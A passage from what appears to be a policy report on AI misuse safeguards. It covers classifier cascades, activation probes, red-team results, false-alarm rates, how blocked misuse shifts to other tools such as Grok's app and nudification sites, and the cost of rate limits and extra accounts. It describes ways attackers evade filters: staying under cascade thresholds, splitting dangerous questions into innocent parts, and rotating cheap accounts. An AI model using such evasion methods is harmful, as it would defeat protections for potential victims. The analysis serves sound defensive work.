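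A cascade also makes the first stage's misses more serious than its false alarms. The first stage can't refuse anything, so its false alarms only use extra computing time. If it sends 10% of harmless exchanges to the second stage, which blocks 0.5% of those, users see a false alarm rate of 0.05%. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier. If the first stage sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the cascade stops about 93%. An attacker who learns how to stay below the first threshold, however, avoids the stronger classifier altogether. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set that threshold low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage.

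Paid testers attacked successive versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk weaknesses | Computing cost, with the 2025 design as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
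| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Cascade with probes (final system) | More than 1,700 hours of testing | Lowest rate of the four | Below 0.04 |

The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model if the 2025 design's 23% overhead also holds for the version in this comparison. In a trial on real traffic, where it could not block anything, the final system had a flag rate of 0.05%. The 2025 system's rate was 0.38%.

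The evidence that the newer systems are stronger is less conclusive than the evidence that they are cheaper. Testing found two high-risk weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the 2025 design's rate, a difference that could easily be luck. Including the results for the cascade of two classifiers brings the total to seven weaknesses in 795,000 queries, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. This is more persuasive, but the sample is still small.

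No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Testers in the paid program had not managed this with the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Results from a paid program therefore depend on who takes part.

### Whether cheap still means weak

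In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe was about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

Google's researchers also tested a cascade, but their probe decides more on its own than Anthropic's first stage does. The system allows a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends it to the language model otherwise. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave the lowest error rate, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the differences may not be real. The error rate can't be used directly as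 a value for *e* because it is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, a weakness that average accuracy hides. They needed new designs to fix this, and even the improved probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. Such a probe resembles the weak filter in the earlier examples.

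Ten months later, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reported better results. The team, from the AI company Reflection AI, built a probe for the company's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score can reflect earlier messages. The team divided long sessions into pieces, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each piece as harmful or harmless. They also ran Kimi K3, a full language model, as a monitor that read the text.

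| | Probe | Kimi K3 as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pieces detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful pieces missed | 6.9% | 27.3% |
| Harmless sessions flagged in calibration | At most 5% | At most 5% |

The probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although it needed one additional graphics processor. It needed less compute than the general-purpose model used as a monitor and was also more accurate, probably in part because it was trained on more than a million labelled examples.

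It is less clear whether the probe would stop a determined attacker. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that people had made against Beam and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had adapted their methods only to Beam. If they had faced the probe, they could have changed their approach each time it stopped them. Persistence also makes a large difference. With Beam's defences held fixed, the study's automated attacker achieved half of 100 harmful goals within 30 queries each and 84% within 256.

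A filter that takes little computing power to run can therefore have a high catch rate, and in a cascade it can be part of a system that takes skilled attackers many hours to break. Computing power therefore no longer forces a choice between weak filters on every system and strong filters on a few. The remaining work is in building and testing the filter. A probe reads the activations of one model, so each new model needs its own, and only a company that runs the model can install it, which rules out a small business that rents access to someone else's model. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of repeated attacks and repairs. That work takes skilled people, who are harder to spread over hundreds of systems than a program that needs little computing power.

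### A billion requests a day

Even a filter with a low false alarm rate can block many harmless requests when traffic is heavy. Suppose AI systems receive a billion requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would block about 500,000 harmless requests a day, and one with a rate of 0.38% would block about 3.8 million.

For a person who makes ten requests a day, a rate of 0.05% means one false alarm about every 200 days, and 0.38% means one every 26 days. If rewording a blocked request takes a minute, the first filter wastes less than two minutes of that person's time a year. Across all users, it wastes about 8,300 hours a day, equal to the work of about a thousand full-time employees, while the second filter wastes about 63,000 hours a day, equal to the work of nearly 8,000.

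The number of false alarms also determines what a flag is worth as evidence. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *e* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

*he* / [*he* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a billion requests include 10,000 harmful ones. A filter with *e* = 0.95 catches 9,500 of them. If it also flags 500,000 harmless requests, only 1.9% of the flagged requests are harmful. The table shows how this percentage changes if harmful requests are more common.

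| Harmful requests | Flags that are real, *f* = 0.05% | Flags that are real, *f* = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.25% |

Raising the catch rate hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. In the bottom row, even if the filter caught every harmful request, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly the share of requests that are harmful.

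A provider can refuse an answer on such weak evidence, since the user can ask again, but it shouldn't close an account because of one flag. Waiting for several flags works better for most people. If false alarms occurred at random at a rate of 0.05%, someone who makes 300 requests a month would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting three or more in a month. But they don't occur at random, because a microbiologist who sets off the filter today will probably ask a similar question tomorrow.

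False alarms also affect the comparison between the two policies. In the running example, the weak filters stop 30% of harmful requests on every system, while the strong ones stop 95% on systems with 40% of the traffic. Suppose both have a false alarm rate of 0.05%, and count only first tries:

| | Weak filters everywhere | Strong filters on a few |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked per day, of 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,800 |
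| Harmless requests blocked per day | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one | 167 | 53 |

The weak filters inconvenience three times as many honest users for each harmful request they stop. To match the strong filters, they would need a false alarm rate of about 0.016%. That may be possible, because a filter that has to catch only the most blatant 30% of harmful requests can use a high threshold. But if a minimum standard set only a catch rate, developers would have no reason to keep false alarms that low. They could meet the standard with a filter that blocked any message containing certain words.

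### Who pays for false alarms

The provider pays for the computing power and can pass the cost on to all its customers. False alarms mainly affect people whose honest work resembles misuse. An average false alarm rate of 0.05% could mean that every user has one request in 2,000 blocked, or that 1% of users have one in 20 blocked and everyone else has none. In the second case, an affected user who makes ten requests a day would have one blocked about every other day.

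Biology researchers are one such group. The nonprofit SecureBio has a benchmark of 542 prompts written by specialists. It separates the most dangerous topics from riskier research that verified scientists should be able to discuss and from benign biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers from early October to early November. Most scores barely changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

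Even after the jump, that model left about 43% of the benign prompts unanswered. This is compatible with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, since some of the benign prompts are deliberately close to the boundary and most people never ask a chatbot about biology at this level. The model may also have had different safeguards. But a biologist asking questions like the benchmark's would have met refusals hundreds of times as often as the average user of the system Cunningham and colleagues tested. The sudden change also shows that a false alarm rate measured at a model's release can be wrong a few months later, so testers have to repeat the measurement.

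Security researchers have a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with an attack closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. Someone asking how a piece of malware spreads may want to write a new version or to remove it from a hospital's computers. The threshold that Alfano and colleagues used could flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. Those were difficult cases, so the rate on general traffic should be much lower. But a security firm's ordinary work consists largely of such cases, so a firm that ran 200 sessions a day might have ten flagged.

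Developers can reduce this burden by giving vetted researchers access with fewer refusals. Researchers without such access may switch to another system when they are wrongly refused, just as misusers may when they are correctly refused. Hugging Face staff did so while investigating a break-in.

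## Measuring how much blocked misuse moves elsewhere

The choice between the two policies often depends on *s*, the share of blocked people who get what they want on an unfiltered system. In the running example with one retry, weak filters everywhere are better once *s* exceeds 47%. A company can see when people stop misusing its own system, but usually not where they go next.

To estimate *s*, researchers have to watch both the restricted system and its substitutes, before and after the change. They also have to estimate how much misuse each would have had without the restriction. The displacement rate is then

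*s* = extra misuse on the substitutes / misuse prevented on the restricted system,

where both amounts are differences from the estimate without the restriction.

Suppose people make 1,000 sexualised images of strangers a week with a chatbot and 500 on other sites. The images are a fad that is already fading, and without a filter the weekly counts would fall to 600 on the chatbot and 400 on the other sites. The company adds a filter, and the counts become 200 and 700 instead. The filter prevented 400 images on the chatbot and 300 of them moved, so *s* is 75%. A simple before-and-after comparison would put *s* at 25%, because it would count 800 fewer images on the chatbot and 200 more elsewhere.

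Private use also makes estimates of *s* too low. Researchers can count images on a public feed, but they can't see people who switch to a private app or to a model on a home computer, so those people appear to have given up. Estimates are also too low when people switch early because they expect a restriction, since their use is already included in the substitutes' baseline.

Better tools can make *s* look too high. If a new image generator makes abuse easier everywhere, researchers may mistake growth on substitutes for displacement. News of a ban can also draw new people to the sites that remain. A comparison group that follows the same trends but does not face the restriction corrects for some of these errors, though researchers still cannot observe private use.

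### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On Musk's social network X, users can tag Grok under a post to get a public reply. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Over 24 hours, the researcher Genevieve Oh found that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

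On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Within a week, it also announced filters to stop people from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled the account's public images around the time of these changes for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou did so a month later for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

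| Sample | Limits on Grok's public account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | None on who could use it | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire, and verified users made 22% of images |
| After 9 January | Paying subscribers only | Verified users made nearly all images |
| 13–14 January | Paywall, with filters announced on 14 or 15 January | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
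| 19 February to 27 March | Paywall and filters | About 3% of image conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person on request |

The rise in the verified share, from 22% to nearly all, does not show how many people gave up. If Grok had been making 100 images an hour, 22 of them for verified users, the paywall would have raised the verified share to 100% whether everyone else left or subscribed. The total would have fallen to 22 in the first case and stayed at 100 in the second.

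AI Forensics took the large fall in images of people in minimal attire as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But the second sample dates from about when X announced its filters, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The paywall, the threat of investigations and a fading trend could also have contributed. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* predicted at the time that the bikini requests would probably fade as the trend passed. It also noted that much of the visible feed seemed to come from adult performers who asked Grok to undress their own pictures for publicity, so some of the fall may have been in images that harmed nobody.

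Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition. They used ten accounts to open the page of Grok's replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the image.

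The two teams counted different things, so the results should not be read as a steady fall from 53% to 10% to 3%. Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after the January limits, and they say they cannot tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased. They do show that it continued, with confirmed cases throughout the five weeks. On one day, these cases made up slightly more than 6% of image conversations.

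The study also shows why it matters whether *s* counts people or images. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, of whom 669 appeared once. The other 170 accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active for 20%. If a better filter had blocked every case, and the one-time users had given up while the repeat users moved to another tool, displacement would have been 20% counted in people and 56% counted in images. The image figure is better for a planner who wants to reduce harm.

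### The app and website that stayed open

The limits covered Grok's public account on X, but the same model was available through a separate app and website. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that free users could still reach the image tools there after the paywall. On 20 January, AI Forensics reported that the separate service was still producing images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity.

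Coverage was therefore much lower than X's announcements might suggest. Suppose 60 of every 100 attempts went through the public account and its filters stopped 90% of those. The filters would block 54 of the 100 attempts, which is strength multiplied by coverage (0.54). If half of the blocked people switched to the app and succeeded there, 73 of the 100 attempts would still work. Someone who watched only the public account would see successful misuse fall by 90%.

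Switching to the app also took users almost no effort, because they got the same model from the same company. Blocked misuse probably moves to another of the same company's products more often than to a competitor's, and this is harder for outsiders to see when the images are private. The company could measure it by checking whether people whose requests it blocked on X made similar requests in the app that week.

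Coverage also varied by country. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* reported that the tool still undressed women in images after X began to set limits by location. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on the platform.

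People who left Grok altogether had many alternatives. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 181 websites that turn photos of real people into nude or sexual images. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Most let users make a few images for free, and some charged as little as $1 for each additional image.

This survey cannot show how many of those visitors came from Grok. It covers December to March as one period, so it has no separate figures for before and after the paywall. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives an earlier count of more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. Comparing the two counts would be misleading, because they cover different lists of sites and the earlier one measures visits rather than visitors.

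Repeating Oh's count after 9 January could have detected even a small shift in misuse to the other sites it covered. If those five sites averaged 79 images an hour each, their combined output would have doubled if 6% of Grok's images had moved to them.

National bans offer another way to estimate *s*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, according to AI Forensics. Researchers could compare visits to nudification sites from those two countries with visits from their neighbours, where the same news circulated but Grok remained available. The comparison would miss people who used a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. The EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). It allows a similar comparison with countries outside the EU.

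### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of celebrities. It shut down in early May 2025, and its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent.

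*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened next on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board where people ask others to make such images. To avoid sending visitors to the other two, the researchers call them Website A, a large forum for sexual material, and Website B, a site where users post and tag sexual images.

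The study used a method called synthetic control. For each fake-image section, the researchers took a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing the weights to match the fake-image section's weekly activity before the House vote. They used the mix's activity after the vote to estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected, to see how often such a large gap between actual and estimated activity appears by chance.

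| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra new contributors a week | Chance of so large a break (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | 0.10 |
| Website A, AI and deepfakes | 737 | 111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 | No reliable estimate | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No reliable estimate | 0.17 |

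The *p* values in the table are for posts. On 4chan, the lowest possible *p* value was 0.10 because the test had only nine comparison boards. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% were requests for fake sexual images of someone.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the law and the shutdown mainly moved activity to other sites. The data are good evidence that combined activity on these three sites did not fall, but the increase is too large to be displacement alone. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Websites A and B together gained 840 a week. Dividing 840 by 130 would give an *s* above 6, but *s* is a share and cannot exceed 1. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than its average near the end, but probably not six times busier.

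Better AI tools could explain much of the rest. Video generators were improving quickly in 2025, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the change that made fake images easy to produce in 2022. Better tools would increase posting in sections for AI images but have little effect on the ordinary pornography in the comparison mix. The synthetic control estimate would then count that growth as an effect of the law and the shutdown.

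The timing also makes it unclear what caused the increase on Website A. Activity there began to rise above its comparison mix in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for much of late April. The estimated increase hardly changed when the researchers moved the start date for Website A back to March, so the rise is real.

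The study also ended too early to test the law's main requirement for websites, which is to remove reported images within 48 hours. The data run to September 2025, but the requirement applied only from May 2026, according to Ding and colleagues. The researchers found no evidence of removals, as one would expect before that date.

Displacement can change who is harmed. MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan has no such rule. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that 56% of 24,105 fake sexual images and videos collected from 4chan's request board in early 2026 showed people who were not celebrities. If someone who used to make videos of film stars now fulfils requests for pictures of classmates, the count of images would stay the same even though the harm may be greater.

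### Model files that survive a ban

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models. Many of its files are adapters, small add-ons that make a general model better at one thing, such as drawing a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models there that users had labelled as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads. In April 2025 Civitai banned all content that depicts real people.

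*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that Civitai hosted 33,804 adapters for real people, and that users copied about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face after they were banned. If each file counts equally, displacement is about 15%. This is a low estimate because it covers only one destination and any number of people can use one copy. If users saved the most popular files first, the 5,000 models could account for most of the original downloads.

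Many banned files also survive elsewhere. Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all of them on a single archive of files from other sites. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them. The researchers could count only models that had survived, so the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive.

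A ban on adapter files can also lead people to change methods. Adapters used to be necessary for a convincing likeness, which made celebrities the easiest targets because so many photos of them exist. Newer tools need only one photo, so losing an adapter matters less. Counting only adapters would miss misuse that moves to these tools.

Events in 2022 suggest that displacement can stay low until a good substitute appears. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April of that year and filtered its training data, users' requests and the generated images. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, with a filter that users could turn off. People soon used it to build tools for making sexual deepfakes, and DALL-E 2's filters could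 not prevent this.

To measure displacement, researchers need a list of the places where misuse could go. Ding and colleagues mapped 11 kinds of technology that contribute to these images, from training data and models to app stores, search engines and payment companies. The map also shows where several substitutes depend on the same supplier. They cite an audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let users sign in through Google. If one of these companies restricted the sites that use its services, it would affect many substitutes, so fewer blocked users would find another site, at least until the operators changed suppliers.

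### Text and cyber misuse

There is much less evidence on where people go when a chatbot refuses to write a scam or help with malware, but substitutes are available. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models whose safety training someone had altered. More than half were in a format designed for ordinary home computers, and together they had tens of millions of downloads. A blocked user can therefore download an altered model without knowing how to remove a model's refusals.

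However, downloads are a poor measure of displacement. One person may download several versions, automated programs also download files, and many people want a model without refusals for fiction or security research. A download rarely shows whether another chatbot refused the user first.

AI companies' threat reports have the opposite weakness, because they can describe a few actors in detail but cannot show what share of blocked actors move elsewhere. A company that bans a fraud gang may find signs that the gang also used other models. But it investigates only the cases it notices, which are more likely to involve large or persistent operations, and it cannot see what the gang does after the ban. A better estimate would require several companies to agree on a way to recognise the same actor, then count how many of those banned by one company appeared at another within a month. Even this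 count would miss people who switched to a model on their own computer.

Until someone makes such a count, the best guide to how much misuse moves is how good the substitute is. A scammer loses little by switching to a weaker model, because even a weak one can write a convincing email, but a weaker model may not help with a difficult break-in.

### Why AI misuse moves more easily than street crime

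Criminologists often find that only part of the crime prevented in one place moves to another. To steal elsewhere, a burglar who finds better locks on one street has to travel, learn a new neighbourhood and accept a different risk of arrest, and may decide it is not worth the trouble.

Studies of online bans have found more mixed results, according to a review by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Some found that a ban reduced activity and abuse on the original platform, while others found that users carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places. The same ban can have both effects. In 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed two weeks after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly at sites outside US jurisdiction. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

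AI users can move even more easily. They can paste a refused request into another chatbot within seconds, while members of a banned forum have to find a new community and rebuild their reputations there. The displacement rates criminologists find for street crime therefore probably underestimate how much AI misuse moves elsewhere.

Small obstacles still stop some people, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that such friction meaningfully reduces harm even when it cannot prevent all of it. Many of the people who asked Grok for nudified pictures on X were already using the site, saw others do it and needed only to type a reply. Finding a nudification site, uploading a photo and perhaps paying takes more effort and is harder to treat as a joke.

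### Putting the estimates into the formula

The table puts a range of values for *s* into the strong policy's formula, 1 − *c*·*e*(1 − *s*). It uses the running example's 95% strength and 40% coverage, except for tasks that only filtered systems can do, where coverage is 100%. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured *s* directly for any of these kinds of misuse.

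| Kind of misuse | Basis for the range | Plausible *s* | Misuse that succeeds under strong filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images requested on a public feed | Split between one-time and repeat users of Grok | 0.2–0.6 | 70–85% |
| Images from dedicated deepfake communities | No fall on three other sites after MrDeepFakes closed | 0.5–1 | 81–100% |
| Sharing of banned model files | At least 15% of files moved from Civitai to one other host | 0.15–1 | 68–100% |
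| Scam emails and other simple text | Many adequate substitutes, but no count of people who switch | 0.2–0.9 | 70–96% |
| Tasks that only filtered systems can do | No good substitute yet | 0–0.1 | 5–15% |

For dedicated deepfake communities, the whole range is above 47%, which favours weak filters on every system, provided they reach every system. For public-feed images, model files and simple text, the evidence is too weak to show which policy is better.

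For public-feed images, uncertainty about *s* matters little. With one retry, weak filters let through 74% of misuse at *s* = 0.2 and 83% at *s* = 0.6, so the two policies never differ by more than about five percentage points. A planner can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or false alarms.

An error about tasks that only filtered systems can do would be much more serious. If an open-weight model became good enough for such a task and *s* rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the share of misuse that succeeds would rise from 15% to 81%, even though the filters had not changed. A planner who relies on strong filters therefore has to test new open-weight models on the most dangerous tasks as soon as the models are released.

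## Setting rate limits, payment walls and identity checks

A rate limit counts requests and ignores their content, so it treats a fraudster and a novelist the same way. This is crude, but users cannot get around a rate limit by rewording their requests, as they can with a filter.

How much a limit helps depends on how many requests the harm takes. Suppose a chatbot allows 100 requests per account per day:

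| What the misuser wants | Requests needed | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer that is enough by itself | 1 | No delay |
| An even chance of passing a filter that stops 99.9% of tries | 693 | 7 days |
| 1,000 sexualised images of strangers | 1,000 | 10 days |
| 10,000 scam messages, each written for one victim | 10,000 | 100 days |

Some serious projects need only a few requests. Brown and colleagues allowed their simulated attackers at most twelve calls to a leading model for each harmful biology question. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time. When a weaker model split each question into innocent-looking parts, the attack produced the right answer about 51% of the time, though guessing accounts for some of that because the questions were multiple choice. A limit of 100 requests a day would allow eight such questions.

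A cap on the amount of text or the number of images works better than a cap on requests, because a scammer who wants 10,000 messages can ask for 50 at a time and make 200 requests instead of 10,000. A spammer who sends everyone the same message needs one answer from the AI system and an ordinary email program, so only the email provider's limits can slow the spam down.

### Joining a limit to a filter

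Rate limits are most useful when combined with a filter, because they restrict how often someone can try to get past it. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent. By the retry formula, someone who makes 10 attempts in a day has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while someone who makes 1,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once (99.996%). The provider can count only blocked requests toward the limit, so most honest users are unaffected.

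A patient person can still get around this limit. At 10 attempts a day, the chance of success passes 50% after a week and reaches 95% after 30 days. A person with 100 accounts can make all 1,000 attempts on the first day.

Bans take care of patience but not of extra accounts. If the provider closes an account after five blocked requests, each account gives its owner a 4.9% chance, and a persistent misuser uses up about 20 accounts on average before one succeeds. In general, if a new account costs *a*, the filter stops each attempt with probability *w*, and a ban follows *m* blocked attempts, the average cost of one success is

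*a* / (1 − *w*ᵐ).

To use the formula, a planner needs the price of an account. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, vendors sell the text-message confirmation that most sites require at sign-up for an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Paying a person to open the account costs more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of online marketplaces, puts the price at $12 to $15, with up to 100 people working at once. With a ban after five blocked attempts, the average costs are:

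| Price of a new account | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $5 | $52 |
| $4.93 | $101 | $988 |
| $15 | $306 | $3,006 |

Making accounts ten times as expensive raises the attacker's cost as much as cutting the filter's misses by 90%. A developer that has spent a year improving its filter may therefore find it cheaper to work on its sign-up page next. If accounts were free, the rate limit would only slow the attacker down.

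### What a new account really costs

The Cambridge prices cover more than 500 social media and commercial platforms, so the price of an account with an AI company may differ. Prices are low because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of sites, and vendors run thousands of cards at once. They are higher in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

Cheap confirmations don't always work. When the researchers tried to confirm US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms block. If a buyer also pays for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the cost of each successful confirmation from $0.26 to $1.24. A provider can therefore raise the price of an account by rejecting phone numbers from bulk suppliers,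 without asking honest users for anything new.

Well-funded groups have bought or created thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, to train their own models. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Even if each account were limited to 100 requests a day, a network of that size could send two million a day.

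Hobbyists do something similar on a smaller scale. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots into services other programs can call. They traced 1,588 routes to the underlying models, and 304 of these (19%) could choose or rotate among accounts to combine their free allowances. Of the 62 providers whose terms the team could read, 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims on a free allowance. Most people who use these projects probably want free computing rather than help with a crime, but someone planning a crime can download the same code.

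Identity checks raise the price of extra accounts further but do not make them impossible. The study of hired workers describes how an attacker could pay one person to open a verified account and another to act as its owner. When a reseller owns the account, an ID check identifies the reseller and not the person who typed the request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in discounted, unofficial access to leading models, which grew partly because official prices are too high for many students and independent researchers, and partly because providers exclude some countries.

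A payment wall works like other sign-up costs. A $20 subscription brings the price of 100 accounts to $2,000 and puts off many people who only want to play a prank, though Grok's paywall on X left a free app available. With a charge for each request, 10,000 requests cost the same from one account as from 100, so extra accounts gain the buyer nothing unless the payment cards are stolen. Neither charge does much to deter someone who needs only one answer. Both also send some honest users to resellers, where their ordinary requests help hide misuse. Anthropic found that the reseller network mixed the copying campaign with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

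### A cap on everyone that did not lower the total

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, began to limit each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while the site improves its tools for handling the large number of AI-assisted papers. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as in September 2024. The number rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

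A per-person cap limits the heaviest users, but the total also depends on how many people there are. Suppose 10,000 people submit one paper each and 100 people submit 20 each, for a total of 12,000 papers. A cap of two papers per person lowers the total to 10,200. If the number of people then grows by 18%, the total returns to about 12,000.

However, the October figure does not show that the cap failed, because submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month on average and could have risen even if the cap had prevented hundreds of papers. Lowering the total was also not the main aim. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors was sending in many poor papers and taking up too much of the volunteer moderators' time. A better test would be whether honest authors now wait less. A day after the announcement,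 the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large team can avoid it by taking turns.

The arXiv example is even weaker evidence about AI misuse. Almost everyone who submits a paper wants to publish under their own name and has a reputation to lose, and since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. A scammer, by contrast, can open a second chatbot account under any name. arXiv's cap might therefore restrain individuals better than a chatbot's limit would, even though arXiv's total went up.

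### One cheap check against three kinds of attacker

Google's records of attempts to break into its users' accounts give a much clearer measurement. When a sign-in looks suspicious, such as one from a new country, Google asks for further proof that the person owns the account. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, counted how often attackers failed these checks in a sample from early 2018. The sample had 300,000 checks on automated bots, 50,867 on phishers (who trick people into typing their passwords on fake pages), and 453 on attackers targeting a particular victim. The margins of error are in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

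| Extra check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last sign-in | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | No data |
| Code sent by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of two attacks |

The same text-message code stops every bot in the sample but fails in about a quarter of the checks in targeted attacks. Some of the bots may only have been testing whether a stolen password worked and never tried to pass the check. Casual misusers similarly make a safeguard look strong when they give up.

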